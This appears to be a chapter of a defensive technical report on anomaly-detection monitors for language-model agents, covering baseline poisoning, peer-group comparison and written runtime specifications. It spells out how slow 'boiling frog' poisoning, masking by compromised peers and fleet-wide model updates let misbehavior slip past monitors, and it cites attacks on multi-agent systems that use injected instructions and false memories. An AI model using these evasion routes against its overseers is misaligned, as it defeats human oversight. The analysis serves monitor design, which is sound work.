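Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, extended a shorter paper of 2010 on one of the simplest detectors. It represents each event as a point, that is, a list of numbers, and stores the mean c of the points it has accepted. It accepts a new point x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r,

where the left side is the distance between the point and the mean, and r is a fixed radius. An accepted point updates the mean. A rejected point raises an alarm and has no effect on the mean. Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed partly because a detector that also learned its radius would be open to attacks on the radius. Denning's test has this weakness, since its limits widen with the measured spread.

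In the worst case, the adversary knows the detector's current mean and supplies all the new data. An accepted point lies at most r from the mean, so it can move the mean by at most r divided by the number of points that the mean represents. If the detector keeps its n original points and every later one, each new point counts for a little less than the one before. After i accepted points, the total movement is at most

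r/(n + 1) + … + r/(n + i) ≤ r × ln(1 + i/n).

If the window has a fixed size n and each new point replaces an average one, each new point can move the mean by r/n, so i points can move it by r × i/n. Discarding a random old point instead moves the mean by the same amount on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point most similar to the new one, which should keep the window varied. In simulations, the movement was still proportional to the number of points, and in data with many dimensions the mean moved faster than when average points were replaced.

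The table applies these formulas to n = 1,000. Its last column is for an adversary who supplies only part of the data, a case explained below.

| Shift of the mean | Points needed if all data are kept | Points needed with a fixed window | Share of new data needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06r | 62 | 60 | 6% |
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5r | About 147,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

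Forgetting old data reduces false alarms after legitimate changes, but it also makes poisoning easier. To shift the baseline by 5r, an adversary needs about 29 times as many points against the detector that keeps all its data as against the one that forgets. For a shift of 0.06r, the two numbers are nearly the same.

Replacing an average point is mathematically the same as the nightly aging in IDES, and a half-life of 30 days corresponds to a window of about 44 days. If a monitor of the purchasing agent's daily calls has this half-life, a mean of 40 and a fixed radius of 16, moving the mean by one radius, to 56, takes at least 44 days. If the monitor instead started with a year of counts and never forgot any, the same shift would take about 627 days. But that monitor would also be slow to adjust to a legitimate change. If the agent's normal count rose to 50, the mean would take a year to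 move halfway there, compared with 30 days for the monitor that forgets.

### When the adversary controls only part of the data

A monitor in use normally also receives ordinary data, which pull the mean back. Let ν be the adversary's share of the new points, and D the distance the mean has moved so far, measured in radii. If the ordinary points remain centered on the original mean and the detector accepts all of them, each new point changes D by an expected

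[ν − (1 − ν) × D] / n.

The adversary's push stays the same, while the pull of the ordinary data grows with D. The two balance at

D = ν / (1 − ν),

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the poisoning continues. With 5% of the data, an adversary can move the mean by 0.053 radii, and with 20% by a quarter of a radius. A larger window makes the movement slower but doesn't lower the limit.

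Kloft and Laskov checked the formula on ten days of real web requests to a German research institute and on 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary of normal requests. By the formula, an adversary would therefore need to control 5.5% of the traffic for the closest exploit and 15.2% for the most distant. In simulations, poisoning failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6% for the closest exploit, and failed at 14% and succeeded at 16% for the most distant.

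The formula was therefore accurate, but the exploits were so close to the boundary that they fall in the range of the table's first two rows, where keeping all data offers little more protection than a window of the same size. Generating 5% of the traffic on a busy public website may be too expensive, but for a company that receives 300 invoices a day, 5% is only 15 invoices.

The limit also depends on its assumptions about ordinary data. If steel prices rise while one supplier inflates its invoices, the honest suppliers' invoices push the mean in the same direction, and the limit no longer holds. The pull of ordinary data also weakens once the mean has moved so far that the detector rejects some of them. Kloft and Laskov therefore proposed to stop learning if the false alarm rate exceeds a set level α. The expected displacement is then at most

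[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than 0.053.

Other detectors require separate calculations. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples an adversary would need against three widely used detection methods, so that an organization can judge before deployment whether a detector is robust enough to be useful.

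### Slow poisoning and the ANTIDOTE detector

A more complex baseline can be easier to move. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that watches a whole network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. For example, the purchasing agents read more invoices and make more payments on busy days, so a plot of the two counts forms a narrow band. A day with many payments and few invoices falls outside the band, even if neither count is unusual alone. The PCA detector similarly flags new observations that lie far from the normal directions.

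An adversary can add traffic that varies in the direction of a planned attack. After retraining, the detector treats variation in that direction as normal, so the attack no longer stands out.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a dissertation by one of the team, reports tests on data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites and therefore 144 possible source-to-destination traffic flows. The detector was trained on one week of traffic and tested on simulated attacks in the next. Without poisoning, it missed 3.67% of the attacks. It missed 28% when an adversary who could see only one network link added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links during the training week, and 38% when the adversary could see the whole network. An earlier report, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*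 (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gave a miss rate of 24% for a 10% increase in traffic.

The team also tested "boiling frog" poisoning, in which the extra traffic grows over several weeks while the detector retrains weekly. At 5% growth a week, the detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks, and at 15% it missed more than 70%. Reaching a 50% miss rate in a single week took an increase of about 18%. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, so the slow method eventually needs almost as much extra traffic, but it avoids a sudden jump.

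The detector had some protection because it discarded any time interval it flagged before retraining on the rest. At the slower growth rates, this removed only about 5% of the adversary's traffic. At 15% growth, it removed much more at first, but after a month the detector had trained on enough poisoned data that its rejection rate fell to the same level. Lane and Brodley's profiles had the same problem, since their own classifications also determined which data they learned from.

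ANTIDOTE, the team's replacement, changes the original detector by using a median-based measure of spread to find the normal directions and medians to set the alarm threshold. For a given amount of extra traffic in a single week, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as the original. The difference was larger in the slow tests, where after ten weeks of 2% growth the original missed more than 50% of attacks and ANTIDOTE fewer than 20%. At 5% and 15% growth, ANTIDOTE's misses peaked after a few weeks and then declined, because the poisoned data became conspicuous enough for it to reject.

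These tests of slow poisoning used simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed, whereas the real Abilene traffic varied so much between weeks that the PCA detector often performed poorly even without an adversary. The poisoning was also designed for the original detector. The version that had damaged that detector most was the least effective against ANTIDOTE, which suggests that an adversary who adapted to ANTIDOTE might do better. Nelson left the worst case as an open question.

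### What the defenses cost

ANTIDOTE uses robust statistics, which a minority of extreme values cannot move far. If five daily call counts are 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44, and the last one becomes 140, the mean rises from 40 to 59.2, but the median stays at 40 and the median distance from it stays at 2. In Nelson's tests, ANTIDOTE was slightly less accurate than the original detector on clean data, but already more accurate with 5% extra traffic.

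Median-based statistics stop protecting a baseline once most of its data are bad. They also don't help when every value drifts a little. For a 30-day window under steady drift, replacing the mean and standard deviation with median-based estimates lowers the next value's distance from normal from 1.79 deviations to 1.39, so a purchasing agent whose calls increase every day would look even more normal.

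Another defense is to limit how much any one source can contribute to the baseline. If no supplier may provide more than 5% of the invoices from which the monitor learns, then by the formula one supplier can shift the baseline by at most 0.053 radii, and two cooperating suppliers by at most 0.11. The company has to know who is behind each source, because one adversary could operate under several supplier names. The limit also distorts the baseline even when no one is attacking. If the main steel supplier sends 40% of invoices but counts for only 5%, its ordinary invoices are more likely to look unusual.

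Kloft and Laskov considered limits on traffic insufficient on their own and recommended combining them with the false alarm cut-off. They suggested holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until the system had a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. Purchasing agents produce far less data than a web server. If the normal false alarm rate is 0.1% and the cut-off is 0.5%, ten days of invoices from all 30 agents would produce about 3 false alarms at the normal rate and 15 at the cut-off, which are clearly distinguishable, but a single agent would need 300 days to process as many invoices. Someone also has to determine which alarms are false, and a legitimate change in the work can trigger the cut-off.

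A more ambitious defense is to clean the training data. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) write in *Casting out demons* that most realistic datasets contain some attacks and are too large to clean by hand. Their method trains many small models, each on one slice of the data, and checks every item against all of them. Most of the models flag an attack that appears in only a few slices, so the system can remove it before training the final detector.

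Long-running poisoning weakens this defense because it affects many slices. Kloft and Laskov add that an adversary who knows the small models could choose data that all of them accept. Cleaning can also remove rare but legitimate behavior. If each slice covers a week, the busy last day of the quarter appears in only one of 13 slices. The models for the other 12 slices would probably reject it, and a detector using the cleaned baseline would then raise an alarm at the end of every quarter.

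A frozen copy doesn't stop an adversary from poisoning the rolling baseline, but it makes the total change visible. In the example of 5% weekly growth, comparison with a baseline from before the first week would show an increase of about 16% after three weeks, while comparison with last week's baseline would show only 5%. For applications built on language models, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) similarly recommends comparing current inputs with a "golden" reference taken from training data or a curated set.

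The main drawback is the effort of reviewing legitimate changes, which would have been considerable for traffic as variable as Abilene's. Updating the copy also makes poisoning possible again. *From Admission to Invariants* guarantees detection of agent drift only if the reference never changes after the agent is approved. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defense against hidden triggers in agents trained by trial and error, acknowledges that its benign baselines may need recalibration when an agent's policy is updated. If the recalibration uses recent behavior that nobody has checked, an adversary can shape that behavior in advance.

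A frozen copy can also be unreliable if the data it came from was contaminated. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measured this for an image classifier with a hidden trigger. When 5% of the trusted reference images contained the same trigger, the best of three detector variants fell from an AUROC of 0.997 to 0.878. The same amount of contamination with a different trigger had no effect. For a company, a few overlooked payments to a fraudulent supplier in the reference data may therefore matter more than a larger number of unrelated errors.

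### What carries over to agents

The running-mean calculation applies to any stream of numbers, including an agent's payments. But ν, the attacker's share of the data, is hard to estimate because one party may supply much of what an agent reads. Suppose the 30 purchasing agents share a baseline of payment amounts with a mean of $2,000 and a radius of $1,500, so the monitor accepts payments up to $3,500. A supplier with 5% of the invoices could raise this limit by about $80. The steel supplier, with 40%, could raise it by $1,000, to $4,500. The monitor would then reject ordinary payments below $1,500, so a false alarm cut-off might stop the change earlier.

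If the company instead keeps a separate baseline for each supplier, which seems more precise, each supplier controls all the data in its own baseline. Then ν is 100%, and other suppliers' ordinary invoices no longer pull the mean back. The written limit of $5,000 still works in either case because the monitor doesn't learn it from data.

An adversary can also influence an agent's behavior more than its share of the agent's inputs suggests. One poisoned request in network traffic adds one data point, but an agent with memory can read one poisoned document and act on it in hundreds of later sessions, all of which enter its baseline. In a review of earlier attacks on agents' memories, Pan and colleagues cite work in which a few carefully written records were enough to take control of agents that retrieve stored text. Such attacks target the agent, but they can also poison the monitor that learns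 from its behavior. Once the monitor's data on a supplier consist entirely of payments to a false account, no robust statistic can recover the old pattern from them. A baseline drawn from many agents would dilute the effect if the others don't share the same contaminated source.

Recent evaluations of agent monitors have mostly left out such poisoning. Abbasi and colleagues recorded how test conditions differed from training in each evaluation. The Agent-Sentry evaluation used new tasks and prompt styles, and the Skynet evaluation used unfamiliar types of anomaly, but no deliberately corrupted training data appeared in either of them or in the evaluations of TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), which uses language models to investigate intrusions, assumes that its normal data come from a trusted environment and explicitly excludes poisoning. *BehaviorGuard*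 leaves attackers who try to minimize drift to future work.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) deliberately contaminated the normal data that its detectors learned from. It kept the data used to set alarm thresholds clean, and notes that this may be optimistic. An agent monitor that learns both its baseline and its thresholds from the same traces would not have that advantage.

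*ConfGuard* (2026) reports the closest measurement for agents. It tests a monitor for language-model agents that arrange machine maintenance based on predictions of how long equipment will last. The adversary distorts these predictions so that the agent orders unnecessary work on a healthy machine. The monitor compares each new prediction with a history of those it has accepted. Against a standard distortion designed without regard to the monitor, this check reduced the adversary's success rate from 100% to 14.2%.

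A covert adversary could do better by keeping each change small enough for the monitor to accept. Each accepted prediction joined the history against which the monitor judged the next one, which *ConfGuard* calls "history poisoning". The limit on each change still slowed the attack. In one configuration, the adversary needed at least 3.4 prediction windows to cause a false alarm on a healthy machine, and the accepted history showed a steady downward trend that a separate test might detect.

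This is small-scale baseline poisoning, limited to one machine's record and one predicted number. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much poisoned activity it takes to move a learned profile of an agent's tool use over weeks of retraining, as Nelson and colleagues did for network traffic. A company can calculate limits for a simple mean, but it has no comparable figure for a detector such as TraceAegis, where a single accepted run can permanently add a new sequence to the profile.

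## Card accounts compared with their peers, and the same idea for agents

Someone who changes an agent slowly can poison a baseline built from that agent's past. A comparison with other agents on the same day is harder to defeat this way, because each small change moves the agent farther from the rest. The best-documented method of this kind, peer group analysis, comes from research on card fraud and compares each account with others that have behaved like it.

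### How peer group analysis works

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, summarize an account over a period with three numbers: the mean amount spent, the number of transactions, and how widely the transactions are spread over 17 categories (16 groups of merchants, plus cash machines). They measure the spread as entropy,

H = −Σ p_m × ln p_m,

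where p_m is the share of transactions in category m. A card that pays only for fuel has an entropy of 0, and one that pays equally often in four categories has an entropy of 1.39. For a purchasing agent, the three numbers could be its mean payment, its number of payments and their spread over types of supplier.

The method then works as follows:

1. It divides three months of history into eight windows and calculates the three numbers for each, which gives 24 numbers per account.
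2. It rescales each window so that all three measures have the same spread across the population and are uncorrelated.
3. For each account, it looks for the accounts with the most similar 24 numbers. These are its peers.
4. Every midnight, it calculates the three numbers for the past seven days and compares the account with its 100 closest peers that were active in that time.

The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance,

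D = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)),

where y contains the account's three numbers, μ is the mean of its peers and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much each measure varies and which measures vary together. If D exceeds a threshold, the method flags the account.

C lets the method detect unusual combinations of measures, which NIDES missed because it scored each measure separately. Suppose the number of invoices the purchasing agents read and the number of payments they make have a correlation of 0.9. An agent one standard deviation above its peers on both counts has a distance of only 1.0. An agent one standard deviation above on payments and one below on invoices has a distance of 4.5, because it is paying for things without reading the invoices.

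A small cohort limits how many measures the method can use. With 29 peers and three measures, the squared distance of an ordinary agent averages 3.6, close to the 3 expected if the true covariance were known. With 20 measures, it averages 83 instead of 20, because 29 agents are too few to estimate 210 variances and covariances well. With more than 28 measures, C has no inverse, so the calculation fails.

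The method does not test accounts on days when they make no transactions, so long inactivity never counts as fraud. This makes sense for cards, but a company would probably want to know if a purchasing agent had stopped working.

### The quarter-end rush

With a single measure, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the peers' mean. On the last day of the quarter, the purchasing agent's 60 calls were five standard deviations above its own average. If the other 29 agents averaged 61 calls that day, with a standard deviation of 3, its distance from their mean was |60 − 61| / 3 = 0.3. With a threshold of 4, comparing the agent with its own history raises an alarm, but comparing it with the cohort does not. Hand (2007), in *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud*, gives the same reason for using peers, noting that many people's spending just before Christmas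 is unusual compared with their own past.

The cohort can also reveal an agent that fails to change when its peers do. If the agent had made 42 calls that day, the count would have been half a deviation from its own history but more than six from its peers. The agent might have stopped receiving some of its invoices.

Comparing an agent with its cohort also detects slow drift, such as one agent's calls rising a little every day while its peers' do not. It does so about as soon as a frozen baseline would, but without raising alarms whenever the whole company is busy.

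### Results on card accounts

The test data came from a bank's records of 4,159 accounts over four months. According to Hand, each account had at least 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months, and 241 accounts had fraud in the fourth. Weston and colleagues built the peer groups from the first three months and tested every active account daily in the fourth.

They evaluated the method with a curve that reflects how many cases a bank can investigate. The horizontal axis shows the share of defrauded accounts the method misses, and the vertical axis shows the share of all accounts it flags per day. A lower curve is better. Random flagging gives a straight diagonal line, so flagging 10% of accounts at random misses 90% of the defrauded accounts.

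Comparing accounts with their peer groups might only identify accounts that are unusual for the whole bank. To check this, the team ran the same method with every other account as a peer and subtracted one curve from the other. They presented the results as plots, without summary numbers. They concluded that some accounts follow their peers closely enough to expose fraud, and that the method finds frauds that do not stand out from the whole population.

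About 5.8% of the accounts in the test were defrauded within a month. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) cites an estimate of 0.04% for active accounts in general, so a much smaller share of the alarms would be real in ordinary use.

### Bad members that hide one another

A peer group may contain defrauded accounts. Hand points out that a fraud that raises no alarm usually stays undiscovered until the customer reads a statement, so a bank cannot remove all the defrauded accounts in advance. Those that remain can cause two errors. In masking, they widen the group's spread so much that another defrauded account looks normal. In swamping, they pull the group toward themselves, so that an account with no fraud looks abnormal.

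Masking takes surprisingly few members. Suppose that m of an agent's n peers are compromised, and the agent is compromised in the same way. However extreme their shared behavior is, the agent's distance from the group on a single measure is at most

√((n − m) / m).

With 29 peers, the limit on an agent's score is 5.3 if one peer is compromised and 3.7 if two are. If three purchasing agents all start making 100 calls a day, or even 1,000, each has two compromised peers, so none of them can reach a threshold of 4.

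Weston and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding from each peer group the accounts that have moved far from their own groups that day. They rank a group's members by how far each one is from its own group and use only the closest 75%. An agent with 29 peers would then be compared with 22 of them, and the compromised agents would be among the first excluded.

The rule also discards the outer quarter of a group in which every agent is normal. If the counts follow a normal distribution, this lowers the measured standard deviation by about 40%, so the threshold has to rise from 4 to about 6.6 standard deviations to keep the same false alarm rate. With these settings, eight agents that misbehave in the same extreme way are still flagged, but nine are not. If most of the cohort is compromised, the rule discards the normal agents instead.

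### Choosing the cohort

Some accounts have no real peers. To identify them, Weston and colleagues calculate the average squared distance between an account and its group members over time, using the rescaled measures. With three such measures, the squared distance between two randomly chosen accounts averages 6, so a group with a value near 6 matches the account no better than randomly chosen accounts would. The team also ran the comparison with the whole-population detector on screened data, but did not report how many accounts had usable peers.

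The size of the group also matters, because a handful of very similar accounts gives an uncertain average and a very large group hardly differs from the whole population. In an abstract for another presentation of the work, Weston, Hand and colleagues describe choosing the size automatically for each account.

The card method infers groups from behavior, but an organization can also assign them. Weston and colleagues mention grouping employees by job description and, in systems that look for health care fraud, grouping doctors by specialty and region. A company could likewise put all agents that buy steel in one group.

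An assigned cohort is available on an agent's first day, which is when Denning wanted to compare new users with their peers, and it doesn't depend on anything the agent does. The company can digitally sign each agent's group membership so that nobody can quietly move an agent to a group with looser habits. But a label may be too broad or out of date. In Bolton and Hand's example from banking, people with their first credit card usually start cautiously, while people who transfer a loan from another card do not, so "new customer" would be a poor cohort for either group.

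An inferred cohort can pick up such differences without anyone having to describe them, but it needs a history, which may already include bad behavior. Suppose three of the purchasing agents have paid an unapproved supplier since their first day. A monitor that groups agents by how similar their payments are will match these three with one another, and each will look normal. A cohort of all 30 agents would be better at exposing them. Regrouping can also undo the protection against slow drift, because a monitor that chooses new peers every month may move a drifting agent into a group that matches its new behavior.

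It therefore seems sensible to choose an agent's peers only from its assigned role, using behavior to find the closest ones. If an agent has no close peers in its role, the company could review it instead of letting the monitor look for matches in other roles.

### BankSealer: an account's own past and other customers

A monitor can also use both references. Carminati, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *BANKSEALER*, describe a system for online banking that builds three profiles:

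- The local profile records how often each customer's past transactions had a certain amount, time of day, recipient, country and so on. A new transaction scores higher the rarer its features are in that history.
- The temporal profile compares a customer's daily totals and numbers of transactions with that customer's usual levels, to find frauds that consist of many ordinary-looking payments.
- The global profile groups customers by their overall spending and measures how far each one is from the nearest large group.

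The global profile also fills gaps in the local one. If a customer sends money to a new country, BankSealer looks up how common that country is among similar customers. For a customer with very few transactions, it also uses the local profiles of the most similar customers. A completely new customer has no group yet, so the system compares that customer's transactions with those of all customers.

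Carminati and colleagues tested BankSealer on nine months of data from a large Italian bank, including 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers. The data contained no known fraud, so they added artificial frauds, designed with banking experts, until these made up 1% of the test transactions. The table shows how many of the added frauds ranked among the 1% most suspicious transfers.

| Added fraud | Customers with enough history | Customers with little history | New customers |
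|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login, foreign connection and foreign recipient | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Stolen login, domestic connection and domestic recipient | 84% | 93% | 42% |
| Hijacked transfer to a domestic recipient | 17% | 61% | 3% |
| Daily transfers of €100–500 to a domestic recipient | 28% | 70% | 3% |

The last column shows the limits of using the whole population as a cohort. A foreign transfer from a foreign connection is rare for the bank as a whole, so BankSealer ranked it highly even for new customers. A domestic transfer is common, and the system could not detect that it was wrong for this particular customer. The high figures for customers with little history are partly an artifact, because even an ordinary-looking fraud seems unusual when there are only a few past transactions to compare it with.

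For customers with enough history, the temporal profile made up for some of the local profile's weaknesses. In a separate test that excluded new and rarely active customers, the local profile ranked 37% of the repeated €100–500 domestic transfers correctly, while the temporal profile identified 72% of the affected customers.

Carminati and colleagues found it difficult to infer groups of customers. Most customers formed one dense cloud, with small groups and isolated customers around it, so the researchers had to run their clustering method repeatedly to divide the cloud. Purchasing agents with the same model and instructions might be even harder to separate by behavior, which is another reason to assign them to cohorts by role.

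### When every copy changes at once

A comparison with peers did not detect the model update that made all 30 agents lenient on late invoices, and using the Mahalanobis distance does not help. If every agent's measures shift by the same amount, y and μ also shift by that amount, C stays the same, and the distance doesn't change.

Card accounts belong to different people, who seldom change their habits on the same day except for public reasons such as Christmas. Agents that run on one model share its flaws, and an update reaches all of them at once. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Suppose that each agent's behavior differs from what the company wants by some error, and that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The average of n agents is then only as reliable as the average of

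n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For 30 agents, this is 7.7 if ρ is 0.1 and 1.9 if ρ is 0.5. If the errors are identical, 30 agents are worth one.

A company can make an update visible by introducing it in stages, but the size of the first stage matters. If it updates five agents and all five become lenient on late invoices, each has four lenient agents among its 29 peers. By the masking formula, each agent's distance from its peers cannot exceed 2.5, so a monitor that tests agents one at a time with a threshold of 4 raises no alarm. This limit does not apply if the company updates a single agent first. The company could also compare the average of the five with the average of the other 25.

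After a complete rollout, only a reference outside the current cohort can reveal the change. ADWIN could detect it in the pooled data of all 30 agents if the change was large enough, and a frozen record of the cohort's earlier average would also show it. Agents on a different model would be another check if they do the same work and do not share the flaw.

### Peer comparison among language-model agents

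*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of peer comparison for agents. The researchers simulated groups of language-model agents that all answer the same question, read some of one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The group can then decide by majority vote. In each test, the researchers compromised exactly three agents through malicious instructions, false memories or manipulated tools.

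These agents are peers because they work on the same task at the same time, and a good answer from one should resemble a good answer from another. They are not independent, however, because an agent with a wrong answer can persuade others. In groups of 50 agents without a defense, the attack success rate rose from 5.7% after the first round to 20.9% after the third.

BlindGuard converts each agent's answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network combines this list with those of the agents it communicates with and the average of the whole group. The result is a vector z for each agent, and the anomaly score of agent i is its average similarity to all N agents, with the sign reversed:

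s_i = −(1/N) Σ sim(z_i, z_j).

The network trains only on normal runs. The researchers add random noise to some agents' answers, and the network learns to place normal agents close together and the altered ones farther away. In use, BlindGuard cuts the three highest-scoring agents off from the others.

The table gives averages over four communication structures, and every agent used GPT-4o mini. G-Safeguard is a detector trained on labeled examples of attacks.

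| Attack | AUROC, BlindGuard | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, BlindGuard | Attack success, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions, general questions (CSQA) | 0.79 | 42% | 25% | 19% |
| Malicious instructions, math problems (GSM8K) | 0.69 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Manipulated tools | 0.86 | 44% | 15% | 7% |
| False memories (PoisonRAG) | 0.83 | 23% | 8% | 4% |

G-Safeguard is better than BlindGuard when it has been trained on the kind of attack it faces. But when Miao and colleagues trained both detectors in the setting with malicious instructions and tested them on false memories, G-Safeguard's AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64 and BlindGuard's was 0.73 to 0.79. Better detection of unfamiliar kinds of attack is the main advantage of a reference that describes normal behavior instead of known attacks.

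Much of BlindGuard's performance comes from the comparison itself. When the researchers applied the similarity score directly to the agents' answers, without the trained network, AUROC for false memories on general questions fell by less than 0.05 in every communication structure. For malicious instructions, it fell by 0.07 to 0.20 in three structures and rose slightly in the fourth.

BlindGuard also held up fairly well against attempts to evade it. In one test, one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant as a decoy while the others stayed subtle. In the three structures with complete results, the attack succeeded 17% to 19% of the time with BlindGuard and 31% to 36% without a defense.

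The main tests gave BlindGuard the exact number of compromised agents, three, which a company would not know. A monitor that always isolates three agents would isolate three innocent ones in a healthy group. With a fixed threshold instead, the success rate of false-memory attacks on general questions rose from about 9% to 15% or 16% in two of the four structures and hardly changed in the others. Miao and colleagues did not report how many normal agents the threshold flagged, and they did not test a fault that affected all agents at once.

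The purchasing agents do the same kind of work but handle different invoices, so their individual outputs should differ. A company could send the same invoice to several agents and compare their decisions, as BlindGuard does with answers, but only one agent should be able to pay it. If each invoice went to only one agent, the company would have to compare summaries of many invoices, as Weston and colleagues did with card transactions, and would detect problems later.

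Many groups of agents contain no peers because each agent does a different job. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, monitor systems in which one agent plans the work and others read files, search the web or write summaries. In such a system, a file reader that began to behave like the planner would be a cause for concern, even though it had become more like another agent. Their monitor, itself a language model, represents the system as a network in which agents and tools are points, linked by messages and tool calls. It flags an agent that uses a tool outside its permissions or acts against its declared role. The monitor observes several agents together, but it compares each one with a specification rather than with the other agents. They demonstrated it in two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One.

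## Written specifications: from program rules to agent instructions

A specification does not depend on how any agent has behaved, so a monitor that uses one needs neither a history nor a cohort. SRI used written rules alongside its profiles, but those rules described known violations. In the late 1990s, R. Sekar and colleagues instead described what each program was supposed to do. Researchers now write similar rules for AI agents.

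### Rules for ordinary programs

A program can do damage only through system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to a network. Sekar and Uppuluri (1999), in *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level Specifications*, built a monitor that intercepts each system call before it takes effect. It compares the calls with a specification of the program's behavior, which contains:

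- variables that store facts for later use, such as which user has logged in
- patterns of system calls, including their order and inputs
- a response to each pattern, such as making the call fail or stopping the program

One of their rules applies to fingerd, a server program that gives out information about a computer's users. In shortened form, it reads:

`execve || connect || chmod || mkdir → fail(EINVAL)`

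The double bars mean "or". The four calls start another program, open a network connection, change a file's permissions and create a directory. Fingerd has no legitimate reason to do any of this, so the monitor makes such a call fail the first time it occurs. A second rule lets fingerd read only a few named files.

Other rules depend on the sequence of events. For example, a file-transfer server must identify the client's computer before it opens the password file. Sekar and Uppuluri took such rules from the server's manual page, then checked and narrowed them using records of its system calls. A similar rule for the purchasing agents could forbid any payment before the agent has found the order.

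### Results on the 1999 DARPA data

In 1999, the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a large comparison of intrusion detectors, using simulated traffic from a small government site. The data contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types, according to *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues). In *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, Uppuluri and Sekar (2001) reported that their system detected known and unknown attacks with very few false alarms, and that the specifications took only modest effort to write.

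*Survivable Active Networks* (Bowen, Segal and Sekar, 2001), the group's final project report, gives figures for the part of the data that recorded program behavior, which contained 30 attacks of 11 types. Specifications of legitimate behavior alone detected every attack of nine types and none of the other two. The report gives the detection rate as 82%, which is the share of types detected. The specifications detected 70% of the individual attacks, because the two missed types accounted for nine of the 30. After the researchers added rules for those two types, the system detected all 30 attacks.

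There were no false alarms, but the researchers had corrected the specifications using separate training data, which removed most false alarms in advance. They also considered the attacks too simple to test the method fully and did not expect a perfect score against more sophisticated ones.

The best evidence for the method is that it detected an attack on ps, a standard program. The attack, considered very stealthy in the evaluation, exploited a memory error in an unusual place and then changed file permissions, whereas most such attacks start a command shell. The specification did not mention this attack, but it allowed permission changes only on certain files, so the monitor detected the change regardless of how the attacker made it.

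One of the missed attack types was an "HTTP tunnel", in which a legitimate user installs a program that regularly connects to an attacker's website and sends it confidential data. The rules allowed users to schedule programs and connect to outside computers, so every step complied. Bowen and colleagues could detect the attack only by forbidding scheduled programs to connect to outside networks, although they noted that a user might have a legitimate reason to schedule such a program, such as downloading news or stock prices.

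### Adding learned statistics to the rules

A year later, Sekar, Gupta and colleagues at Stony Brook combined specifications with a learned baseline in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (2002). They explain that specifications produce few false alarms but are less effective than anomaly detection against some novel attacks, especially network probes and denial-of-service attacks. In these attacks, each packet can be legitimate and only the number of packets unusual. An agent that made 100 payments of $4,900 to approved suppliers in a day would present the same problem.

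Their specification is a state machine, which lists the states a process can be in and the permitted transitions between them. For example, a gateway between a company's network and the internet receives a packet, then either passes it on or gives up after 60 seconds. The specification permits both outcomes, since the address may be wrong or the gateway may be faulty. During training, the monitor learns how often each transition normally occurs over periods from 0.001 to 1,000 seconds, overall and for individual senders and receivers.

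An attacker looking for computers to attack sends packets to many addresses, some of which do not exist. Those packets cause a burst of timeouts, so the monitor can detect the search without a rule about searches. A specification for purchasing agents could similarly include a permitted transition for invoices without a matching order. A sudden increase in its use would suggest that someone was sending false invoices, even if the agents refused to pay them.

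The combined method detected all 43 attacks within its scope, about a fifth of the attacks in the DARPA data, and raised 5.5 false alarms a day. The scope was narrow because Sekar and colleagues had written specifications for only two network protocols and excluded attacks that consist of a single malformed packet, since their statistics detect repetition. One of the excluded attacks used a packet with the same source and destination address, which a simple rule could forbid.

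The monitor in this test learned its statistics once and did not update them. With a rolling baseline, it could have come to count a slow rise in timeouts as normal, although the list of permitted transitions would have stayed the same.

### Executable rules for agents

*AgentSpec* applies the idea of runtime rules to language-model agents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, one or more checks and a response. They wrote this rule for an agent that controls a household robot:

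```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Just before the agent pours something, the monitor checks whether the target is on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. The exclamation mark in the rule means "not", so the monitor stops the agent if the target is not on the list, for example if the agent is about to pour water on a laptop. Under other rules, the monitor asks the user for confirmation, carries out a fixed action or has the language model reconsider.

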